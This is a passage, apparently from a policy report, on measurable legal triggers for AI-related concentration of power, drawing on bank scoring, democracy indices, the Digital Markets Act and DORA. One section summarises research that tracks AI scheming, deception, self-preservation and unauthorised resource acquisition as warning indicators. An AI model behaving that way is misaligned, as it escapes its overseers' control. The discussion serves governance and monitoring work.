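Open-ended wording about concentrated power is rare outside these texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules and policies on general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It found that only five provisions on systemic risk assessment addressed concentration of power, compared with 15 on democracy or the manipulation of society and 11 each on loss of control and on weapons of mass destruction.

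Schwab and colleagues decided which provisions to count by using a test for when market structure is a systemic risk. The test covers concentration of advanced AI capability, dependence on a few model or computing providers, and lock-in. It has three conditions. The risk must be able to impair all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. It must come from general-purpose AI and not from the market's structure at large. The provision must also direct an identified actor to assess the risk or keep it under review. The test has no legal force, but it is more precise than anything in the laws they studied, and a legislature could adopt it with few changes.

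In the invented country, the first condition becomes easier to meet each year, as the largest provider's software decides more cases. Somebody would have to choose the point at which a sector is impaired, but by year 4 a failure would stop more than half of all decisions on benefits, tax and procurement, and few people would dispute that a failure would reach it. Because the condition measures harm to the economy, political influence could grow without ever meeting it. Apex's advisers, for example, changed a president's mind about a merger without disrupting any sector.

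The dependence on the supplier meets the second condition if the supplier's systems are general-purpose AI. The empty oversight posts do not meet it, because no AI system caused the vacancies. A review limited to AI would therefore cover the supplier's growing share but not the loss of the people who are supposed to check how the government uses those systems.

The third condition is not met in any of the five years because no law gives anyone the job. Among the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions on monitoring the market for AI models. Both come from the UK's competition authority, which committed in 2024 to watching partnerships between AI companies. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk assessment require anyone to share the findings with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not.

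An equivalent of the British authority in the invented country would also need figures that nobody yet collects. Each ministry knows which systems it has bought and how many of its own decisions they make, but someone would have to add the ministries' contracts together to find the provider's share of the whole government's systems.

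## Indicator-based triggers: measuring concentration over time

If the invented country had someone add up the ministries' contracts each year and calculate the largest provider's share, parliament could order a review once one company supplied more than half of the government's AI systems. This is the simplest kind of indicator-based trigger, with one quantity and one threshold. It can apply without an accident and leaves officials little to interpret. But a company can hold 90 percent of a market that hardly matters, so share alone is a poor guide to how much a state depends on its supplier. Most working triggers combine several quantities.

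### From a worry to a number

Legislators first have to decide what to measure. "Dependence" on a supplier could mean the share of the work it does, the difficulty of replacing it or the damage if it stopped. They then need indicators, which are quantities that change with what they want to measure and can be collected every year at a reasonable cost. Indicators usually come in different units, so combining nine vacant posts with a 90 percent market share requires putting both on one scale and weighting each by its importance.

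The law then has to set the level, or the rate of change, that meets the trigger. Many designs require that level or rate to persist, so that one odd year doesn't count. The law must also attach a consequence, such as a published report, an inspection or a financial requirement.

### The score for globally important banks

Bank regulators have used an indicator-based trigger since 2011. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, designed a score to identify those banks. The Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that the score reflects how much harm a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely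 the failure is.

The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent, and 13 indicators.

| Category | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad; liabilities abroad |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held in other financial firms; liabilities to them; securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
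| Complexity | Derivatives traded privately; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale |

Within a category the indicators count equally, except that underwriting and trading volume carry half the weight of custody and payments. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

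A bank with 3 percent of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. Its overall score is the average of its five category scores. The cut-off is 130, so a bank can count as globally important with an average share of 1.3 percent.

The 2019 edition of the Basel Committee's text scores an imaginary bank as an example. The bank gets 250 for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. It gets 837 for substitutability, mostly because it holds a fifth of all the assets in custody. But the committee caps that category at 500, having found in 2013 that the category had more effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. The cap lowers the bank's average score from about 350 to 282.5, which rounds up to 283.

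Banks above the cut-off fall into buckets, each 100 score points wide. The lowest bucket adds 1 percentage point to the capital a bank must hold against its risk-weighted assets, and the next three add 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percentage points. The cap therefore lowers the imaginary bank's surcharge from 2 percentage points to 1.5. Anyone adapting the method to AI suppliers would probably want to drop the cap, because the problem is mostly that the supplier is hard to replace.

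The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3, Japan's MUFG moved down to bucket 1, and JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. Bucket 5, with a surcharge of 3.5 points, is empty. Regulators keep the top bucket empty so that even the most important bank would face a higher surcharge if it grew. Changes in complexity moved the scores most, as they had in the Financial Stability Board (2025) list.

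If a legislature copied the method, its trigger could miss growing dependence on AI, because every score is a share of a total. No score would change if all the banks doubled in size together. Similarly, a provider's share of the government's AI systems could stay at 50 percent while those systems went from making a tenth of the government's decisions to making nearly all of them. A trigger for dependence needs at least one indicator of how much work AI does overall.

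The method is also slow. The November 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025, and its capital requirements apply from January 2028. On that timetable, figures from the end of year 3 in the invented country would have consequences at the start of year 6, when 2,000 of the 40,000 people who could do the work by hand are left. This delay is tolerable for banks, partly because a bank's importance changes little from year to year.

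Regulators can override the score, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases. To guard against favouritism, it requires a stronger case from a home supervisor that wants to lower its own bank's requirement than from one that wants to raise it.

### V-Dem's rule for a gradual decline

The bank score measures a position at one moment. Political scientists at the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute in Gothenburg wanted to identify a process, so they wrote a rule based on change over time. Their electoral democracy index rates each country from 0 to 1, based mostly on several thousand country experts' answers to detailed questions about elections, the press and freedom of association. A statistical model combines the answers and adjusts for experts who grade more harshly than others.

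An episode of autocratization, V-Dem's term for a sustained move away from democracy, starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several, or if five years pass without a further fall of 0.01. Small annual falls can therefore add up to an episode, and a pause of a year or two does not end it.

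A country might score 0.80, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.69 in five successive years. V-Dem would date the decline from year 2 but could not confirm it until year 5, because the total fall is only 0.06 by year 4 and reaches 0.11 in year 5. The delay doesn't matter to historians, but a law would have to be triggered either by the small early falls, many of which go no further, or by the confirmed total three years later.

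V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 45 countries in episodes of autocratization at the end of 2024 and 19 in episodes of democratization. Neither classification has legal consequences. V-Dem also recalculates its past scores with each annual release, when it adds experts and reruns its model. Scholars can work with revised scores, but a government that lost money because of a score would probably go to court if that score later changed.

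The invented country would not appear on V-Dem's list. Its elections, press and associations are as free in year 5 as in year 1, so its score would barely move. But the rule could easily be applied to a different index.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and publishes the list of banks, has come closest to a usable set of indicators for dependence on AI suppliers. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests asking banks and insurers what share of their AI applications come from outside suppliers, how many critical services rely on a single supplier or on closely connected ones, and how long it would take to switch. Switching time is a similar measure to the recovery time for the invented country's ministries, and most of the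 other indicators would apply to ministries almost unchanged.

The best data come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of AI uses in British finance implemented by outside suppliers rose from 17 to 33 percent. The three most-used suppliers of AI models made up 18 percent of the suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. A trigger based on rate of change could have used that 26-point rise. One reason for calm is that firms rated only 16 percent of the applications from outside suppliers as highly material to their business.

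The data are thinner elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. There was little evidence that any examined in depth how easily a firm could replace its supplier. Firms also classify models differently. When they buy a model and modify it, some report it as an outside supplier's and others as their own, so two firms with the same dependence can give opposite answers. The board proposes no thresholds, and its decisions are not binding.

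In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators, behaviours that would signal trouble if they occurred, from indications, documented cases of those behaviours. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of unintended goals that training happened to reward, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. The evidence then determines a warning level.

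| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail and corrections do not work |

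Tkeshelashvili and colleagues support this method with documented cases of all seven behaviours, some of them in products already in use. But the levels rest on words such as "isolated" and "widespread", so assigning one takes judgement. The indicators also cover only one of the two kinds of loss of control that the paper describes, loss of control *of* AI, in which a system escapes its constraints. They don't cover loss of control *to* AI, in which people gradually hand over decisions. The invented country is a clear example of this second kind, and because its systems do what their operators tell them, it would stay at level 0 for all five years.

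The ladder is still a useful format because, unlike an average, it gives extra weight to several warning signs in the same place. Its steps could describe institutions instead of models. Level 2 might require one ministry that can no longer work without its supplier, and level 4 might require several such ministries with the same supplier and no functioning oversight.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people make. For politics, they suggest the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and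 the complexity of legislation, on the theory that citizens lose influence over laws they can't understand.

Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of GDP, and a researcher could measure the complexity of legislation from published texts. Nobody regularly collects data for most of the other indicators. Existing indicators can also mislead. For example, a welfare reform that spells out claimants' rights in detail makes the law more complex but strengthens the claimants' position. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. They also leave open at what point a loss of influence becomes critical, and nobody can set a threshold without knowing that.

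The AI Power Disparity Index, which researchers proposed in 2025, draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl to treat power as a relation between two parties. It describes each relation by six factors: the stronger party's resources, the means it uses, the behaviour it can affect, how much it can change that behaviour, the costs to it of exerting influence, and the costs to the other party of complying. The initial design covers four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. These form 12 one-way relations, so a full index would need 72 entries, and more if the groups were split into individual companies or ministries.

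The index has no data yet. Its designers want experts to choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because panelists might otherwise defer to the most powerful members. The designers also doubt that the six dimensions can sensibly be combined into one number, and they don't regard equal power as the goal, since a government should have more power to regulate than a company does. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves a legislature with nothing to put in a statute. The index is more useful as a list of questions. In the invented country, for example, one question would be how much the ministry would lose by refusing the provider, a loss that grows every year.

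| Method | Data behind it | Threshold | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for global banks | Yearly figures from large banks | 130 points | More capital |
| V-Dem episodes | Yearly expert ratings of nearly every country | Total fall of 0.10 | None |
| Financial regulators' AI indicators | Surveys in some countries | None | None |
| Indications and warning | Documented incidents and experiments | Six levels, in words | Left to organisations |
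| Disempowerment measures | A few economic series | None | None |
| AI Power Disparity Index | None | None | None |

### An index for the invented country

Three of the invented country's measures can be put directly on a scale from 0 to 100: the share of decisions that AI makes without human review, the largest provider's share of those AI systems, and the share of the 12 oversight posts that are vacant. With equal weights, the index is their average. In year 3 it is (45 + 65 + 41.7) ÷ 3, or 50.6. Over the five years it rises from about 21 to 33, 51, 69 and 83.

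If the trigger is a level of 50, the country meets it in year 3. By then, 22,000 of the 40,000 people who could do the work by hand have gone. The trigger is late, but it improves on an event-based definition, which would never have applied. The country exceeds the threshold by only 0.6 points, so the choice of weights matters.

| Weights | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Passes 30 / 50 / 70 in year |
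| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 20.6 | 33.3 | 50.6 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 2 / 3 / 5 |
| Half on automated decisions | 17.9 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 69.6 | 83.8 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Half on the provider's share | 24.2 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Half on vacant posts | 19.6 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 81.3 | 2 / 4 / 5 |

In this table, changing the weights never moves the trigger date by more than a year, while raising the threshold from 30 to 70 moves it by two or three years. The weights make little difference because all three indicators rise together. Here, committees would do better to debate the threshold than the weights, which they tend to argue about at length when designing indices. The timing matters because the number of trained staff remaining falls from 30,000 in year 2 to 2,000 in year 5.

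The arithmetic doesn't favour a threshold of 50 over 40 or 60. One way to choose is to ask how quickly the state should be able to take the work back. At 8,000 new caseworkers a year, returning to manual work would take about 1.8 years from year 2 but more than three years from year 3. A parliament that wanted the state always to be able to recover within two years would have to set the threshold between 33 and 50. It could also use the recovery time as the trigger instead of the index.

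A trigger based on the rate of change would apply sooner. The index rises by 12.8 points in year 2, so a trigger of 10 points a year would apply then, while three quarters of the trained staff are still in place. But if the index stopped rising and stayed at 83 from year 5 onwards, the trigger would lapse even though the country would be as dependent as ever. V-Dem's rule largely solves this problem. If an episode opened with a rise of 1 point, became official at 10 points and ended only after five quiet years, it would run from year 2 until at least year 10.

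By contrast, a persistence requirement of two years in a row above 50 would delay the trigger to year 4 in this case, and another 11,000 trained staff leave between years 3 and 4.

### Combinations that an average misses

Kim Lane Scheppele raises a fundamental objection to scoring laws against a checklist. *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013) describes how a government can combine rules that work well enough in various democracies into a system that is no longer democratic. Hungary's government defended its laws one at a time by pointing to another country that had the same rule. A checklist that scores each law separately has the same flaw, because it misses the laws' combined effect.

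An average can also give the same score to countries with different levels of concentration. Suppose that in a second country AI makes 90 percent of decisions, the largest provider has a 20 percent share, and five of the 12 oversight posts are empty. Its index is 50.6, the same as the invented country's in year 3, but the largest provider's software decides about 18 percent of cases there, compared with 29 percent in the invented country. An average can also hide a complete failure of oversight. If all 12 oversight posts had been empty in year 1, the invented country's index would have been 48, and the trigger would not have applied.

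An index does not have to be a simple average. V-Dem's electoral democracy index is half an average of its components and half their product, so a very low value for one component pulls the whole score down. For the invented country, a similar index would measure three safeguards: the share of decisions that people review, the share of AI systems from other providers, and the share of oversight posts that are filled. Averaging the mean and the product of these shares, then subtracting the result from 100, gives a danger score of 36 in year 1, 53 in year 2 and 70 in year 3. The country passes 50 a year earlier than it does with a simple average, when it still has 30,000 trained staff. If all 12 oversight posts were empty in year 1, the score would be 74, compared with 48 for a simple average.

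Another fix is to add a condition that other results can't offset. For years the Millennium Challenge Corporation, the US aid agency that held back Tunisia's grant, required countries to pass at least half of the indicators on its scorecard, but a country that failed the corruption indicator normally failed overall. An AI trigger could likewise apply whenever more than half of the oversight posts are empty, regardless of the other figures.

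These repairs deal only with combinations that somebody has thought of. Scheppele points out that governments find new ones, and a formula written in year 1 will not contain them. The index should therefore never be the only way to start a review.

### Counts and expert ratings

Andrew Little and Anne Meng raise a different doubt in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked for a worldwide decline of democracy in data that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders respect term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. They found little sign of a decline over the previous decade, although indices that rely on experts showed a clear fall. Little and Meng suggest that the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the news about democracy was gloomy. They don't deny that democracy has declined in particular countries.

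V-Dem's researchers, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among the experts and found little. Michael Miller argued that the objective data work badly for countries that are already democracies, where much of the recent erosion has happened. An incumbent who controls the television news and wins with 54 percent of the vote probably looks the same in those data as one who is simply popular. But it is hard to rule out some drift in the experts' standards, since nobody has a fixed reference point to check them against.

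The invented country's index consists entirely of counts, so experts' pessimism can't affect it, but it has the weakness Miller describes. Suppose that in year 5 the government filled the nine vacant oversight posts with former employees of the provider. The index would fall from 83 to 58, but oversight would probably be worse than before, because the new officials could certify that everything is fine and an empty office can't. Hungary's early retirement of judges would have had the same effect on a count of vacancies, because the government appointed successors.

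Expert ratings could catch this, but they may have the bias that Little and Meng suspect. A sensible rule would use counts to start a review, because they are hard to dispute, and let the reviewers judge what the counts have missed.

### Gaming

When a measurement has regulatory consequences, people try to change the result. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, dropping one bucket in the framework for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) usually frees $5 billion in capital, and the bank's score uses year-end figures. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, found causal evidence that the scoring system leads banks to shrink some activities in the last weeks of December, a practice known as window-dressing. Jones (2024), in *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules*, reports an earlier estimate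 that, without window-dressing, up to 13 banks in the European Union would have faced stricter supervision and higher capital requirements.

The Basel Committee (2024) responded by proposing to use averages over the whole year. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, answered that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window-dressing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but banks also reduce their activity in December for other reasons, including taxes and levies that depend on year-end figures. Some reactions to the score are also genuine. Jones reports the committee's finding that the role of the listed banks had shrunk in every category of the score over about a decade. If the shrinkage is real, the trigger did what regulators wanted.

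The invented country's index would be much easier to manipulate. It only just passes 50 in year 3, and filling a single oversight post lowers it to 47.8. A ministry could also have clerks click "approve" on decisions the software had already made and count those decisions as reviewed. Reclassifying 2 percent of all decisions this way would lower the index to 49.9. The provider could sell through subsidiaries or resellers to make its share look smaller.

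Each way of gaming the indicator has a known defence. The Basel Committee scores whole banking groups rather than separate subsidiaries, and a law could treat AI suppliers the same way. An auditor could check how long clerks spend on each decision and how often they overturn one. Averaging staffing levels over the year would make it pointless to fill posts in December and empty them in January. But these defences make the indicator more expensive to collect and create more points to dispute.

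Underlying change also limits how long gaming can work. Even if every oversight post is filled, the automated share and the provider's share alone bring the index to exactly 50 by year 4 and to 58 by year 5. A ministry that manipulates only the vacancy figures therefore delays the trigger by a year, or slightly more if the law requires an index above 50. That delay is still valuable to the ministry because the 11,000 staff leave during that year.

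### False alarms

Real entrenchment is presumably rare, and when a condition is rare, even a good test raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a country monitors 200 public bodies, and five are on the way to a dependence they can't reverse. If the index identifies four of the five and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 195, it flags about 24 bodies, and only one in six is a real case.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If each flag leads to a published review that costs $200,000, the country pays about $4.8 million, far less than the cost of retraining tens of thousands of caseworkers. If each flag freezes a contract, 20 public bodies lose systems that were working properly, and parliament would probably repeal the law within a year. A crude index is therefore good enough to trigger a cheap, early response, but a severe response needs much better evidence than any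 of the AI measures can currently supply.

Some false alarms reflect disagreements about values more than errors in measurement. In a well-run digital state, AI might make 85 percent of decisions, one common platform might account for 90 percent of the government's AI systems, and every oversight post might be filled. Its index would be 58, well above the threshold. The formula that borrows from V-Dem would give it 78. That formula catches harmful combinations sooner, but it also raises more alarms about countries like this one. Its citizens might reasonably say that they chose efficiency and kept their auditors. A critic could reply that the auditors would have no alternative to recommend if the platform went wrong. The index would be 58 whether the platform belonged to a private company or to the government's own IT agency.

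## Structural triggers: market position and dependence on one provider

An index like the one for the invented country combines facts about the government, such as its empty oversight posts, with facts about its supplier, while a structural trigger depends only on the supplier's position. Competition and financial regulators already apply such triggers to technology companies, including some that sell AI, but AI law mostly does not use them. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so "enforcement waits on harm".

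### How an institution becomes dependent

Suppose a tax office hires a company whose AI model checks tax returns. Technicians connect the model to the office's databases, write instructions for it and test it on old cases until the results are good enough. Much of this work fits only that model, because a different model with the same instructions will make different mistakes. Over the next few years, the company's servers store past decisions, staff corrections and exceptions that nobody wrote down anywhere else. Managers reorganise the office around the software. Rival suppliers notice that the same company keeps winning and stop bidding.

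Economists call the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier "switching costs". Suppose the office pays $100 million a year and a rival offers the same service for $80 million. If moving costs $30 million in year 2, the office recovers the money in 18 months and should move. If moving costs $150 million by year 5, recovery takes seven and a half years, longer than a five-year contract, so it makes sense to stay. The supplier could raise its price to $110 million before moving would pay for itself within the contract.

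Lost skills make it harder to switch AI suppliers as well as to return to manual work. A careful office would run the old and new systems side by side for a while, and staff would have to decide which was right when they disagreed. Suppose, as before, that the invented country makes 20 million decisions a year, and that the two systems disagree on 2 percent of the automated ones. In year 2 that is 100,000 cases, which would occupy about 220 of the 30,000 trained staff at the year-1 pace of 450 decisions per person. In year 5 it is 340,000 cases, which would occupy about 760 of the remaining 2,000, who also have to handle the cases that still go to a human.

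Governments sometimes leave a dominant supplier. Munich's city government decided in 2003 to replace Microsoft Windows with Linux, a free alternative, and by 2013 it had moved about 15,000 computers. In 2017 the council voted to go back. Munich was replacing desktop software, and its clerks still knew how to do their jobs. Leaving an AI provider could be harder if staff no longer knew how to do the work the AI had taken over.

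AI could also make it easier to switch providers. Models accept instructions in ordinary language, and AI systems can rewrite much of the software that connects a model to a database. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let an office keep the same model when it changes the company that runs it. The Financial Stability Board counts cheaper open-weight models and new suppliers among the main developments since 2024. These changes make switching technically easier, but they do little for an office that has nobody left to judge whether the new system's decisions are correct.

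### Concentration in chips, cloud and models

AI companies depend on suppliers too. According to figures that Stead and Hobbs cite, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia's share of computing power is probably lower, because its chips are expensive.

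Most customers rent computing power through cloud services. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. In the final decision of its cloud investigation in July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. The switching rate is probably the more useful figure for a legal trigger, since a large market share matters much less if customers can and do leave.

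Concentration among model developers is high but less stable. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic and therefore an interest in its success, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. It estimated that OpenAI had 50 percent two years earlier. Spending may change again in 2026, but if OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, its lead wasn't entrenched in any ordinary sense.

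Competition among model developers can hide concentration among their suppliers. A government might feel safe buying from three AI companies even though all three rent from the same cloud service or use the same make of chip. The Financial Stability Board warns of vertical integration, in which one company offers both the models and the infrastructure to train and run them. It accepts that such integration can be efficient, but notes that it implies a high degree of control over computing power, data storage and access to models.

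### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is the most developed law based on market position. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. The European Commission must designate a company as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides a listed service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and has "an entrenched and durable position" or will foreseeably have one in the near future.

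"Entrenched" here describes a position in a market, a much easier standard to meet than the entrenchment of power over a majority of people that Stead and Hobbs define. A company is presumed to meet each condition if it reaches set numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
| --- | --- |
| Significant impact | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
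| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | The user numbers above, in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that it does not meet the conditions for designation despite meeting the thresholds, but it bears the burden of proof. The rule therefore provides most of the certainty of a fixed numerical test while still allowing exceptions.

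The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. It weighs factors such as size, data advantages, vertical integration and lock-in, including switching costs and the habits that keep customers from leaving. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but is expected to become so, the Commission can impose only some of the duties, mainly those that keep the market open. Few laws specify how to act on a forecast of power and match a lighter remedy to the weaker evidence.

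The Commission checks every year for new gatekeepers and reviews existing ones at least every three years. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies for 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It removed Facebook Marketplace's designation in April 2025. Being able to remove a designation matters politically as well as for fairness, because companies will fight a permanent label harder than a temporary one.

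The UK adopted a similar but more forward-looking law in 2024. Before giving a company "strategic market status", the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must look at least five years ahead and assess whether the company's market power is substantial and entrenched. The CMA gave Google this status for search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries and AI search mode built into Google Search, but not the Gemini assistant.

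### Cloud and AI under the Act

Cloud computing has been on the Digital Markets Act's list from the start, but the Commission has struggled to apply the user thresholds to it because cloud services have far fewer direct users than a social network. It opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure in November 2025. In June 2026, it announced its preliminary position that both should be gatekeepers although neither meets the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission pointed to high switching costs and years of market leadership. It also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that each keeps much of the new demand created by AI within its own services.

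The final decision was due around November 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready but the date could slip, and it did. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that the Commission had not yet made the designations, though Reuters' sources still expected them. Once the Commission makes them, the companies will have six months to comply, so their duties would start in mid-2027 at the earliest. They would then have to stop favouring their own products, make their services work with rivals', and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeat offences.

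Stan reports that Amazon's main objection is that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that more rules could deter investment. Unlike a structural trigger, the Data Act's ban on charges for switching cloud provider, which takes effect on 12 January 2027, applies to providers of any size. A rule for everyone avoids arguments about who is dominant, but it burdens small companies that haven't locked in any customers, and it can't deal with problems that arise only when one supplier is very large.

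*Clouded Judgment*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally wary of this sort of regulation, makes the sharper criticism that the Commission confuses being a gatekeeper with being big. The distinction has some force, since a shop that rents servers from AWS still reaches its customers through the open web, whereas an app developer can reach iPhone users only on Apple's terms. The paper also notes that these would be the first designations to rely wholly on qualitative criteria. *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes the opposite view and says the two companies have used lock-in to extract money from European businesses and governments.

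For institutions that depend on one provider, the relevant part of the Act is the factor on lock-in, which under current law only helps to decide whether a company is a gatekeeper. The dispute over gateways matters little here, because a ministry that cannot leave its supplier has the same problem whether or not the supplier is a gateway between the ministry and the public.

The Digital Markets Act's list of services does not include AI models. ICLE concludes that the Commission cannot designate a company for its AI alone unless the product fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. In its April review, the Commission decided against revising the law for now, which leaves generative AI off the list, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Commission will instead assess whether some AI services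 are virtual assistants, which the Act defines as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A general chatbot that books trains and sends emails fits that definition fairly well, but a model that decides benefit claims inside a ministry's computer system hardly does.

The Commission has meanwhile applied the duties of existing gatekeepers to AI. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify what Alphabet must do, one on letting rival AI services work with Android and one on sharing Google's search data. It also brought an ordinary antitrust case against Meta for shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. These actions protect AI companies from rivals that own platforms, but they don't address how much a customer depends on the AI itself.

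If the invented country belonged to the EU, its provider would probably fall outside the Act. A company that sells to a single government might not operate in three member states, and its 40,000 or fewer users at the ministries are far below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission could investigate the provider as a cloud service if the provider hosted the models itself, but the Commission would need to show a significant impact on the whole EU market.

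### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators start by considering how much damage losing a supplier would cause. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, three EU supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system. They look at how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The last criterion, called substitutability, includes whether any real alternative exists, even a partial one, and how hard it would be to move data and workloads to another supplier.

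The authorities published their first list in November 2025, with 19 companies:

- the cloud services AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft
- the software and computing companies Oracle, IBM and SAP
- the IT service companies Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- the financial data and technology suppliers Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk
- the data centre operators Equinix and InterXion
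- the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange

No specialist AI developer is on the list, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services. This may be because financial firms seem to make little use of generative AI for critical functions so far, according to the Financial Stability Board. Size alone doesn't determine which companies are listed, since InterXion and Colt are small compared with many technology companies that aren't on the list.

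Once a supplier is on the list, a lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. If it ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. But the authorities choose these suppliers partly because their customers can't replace them, so such an order might hurt the firms more than the supplier.

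DORA also puts duties on the customers, and these would suit the invented country better. Banks must keep a register of their technology contracts and, before signing a new one for an important function, consider whether it would leave them too reliant on a supplier that is hard to replace. They must also have an exit plan for such services and test it. If the country's ministries had had the same duties from year 1, they would have compiled the figures that nobody collected. If they had also tested their exit plans seriously in year 3, rather than just on paper, they would have learned how much of the work the remaining 18,000 trained staff could do.

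The UK has a parallel regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the Bank of England and two other regulators then set rules for its resilience. The rules took effect in January 2025. In October that year, a fault at an AWS data centre region in Virginia disrupted services around the world for most of a day, including those of Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. Three months later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated anyone and urged it to start by the end of 2026. Because designation is left to ministers, the regime can go unused indefinitely, even when there is a clear candidate such as AWS.

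### Stopping concentration early

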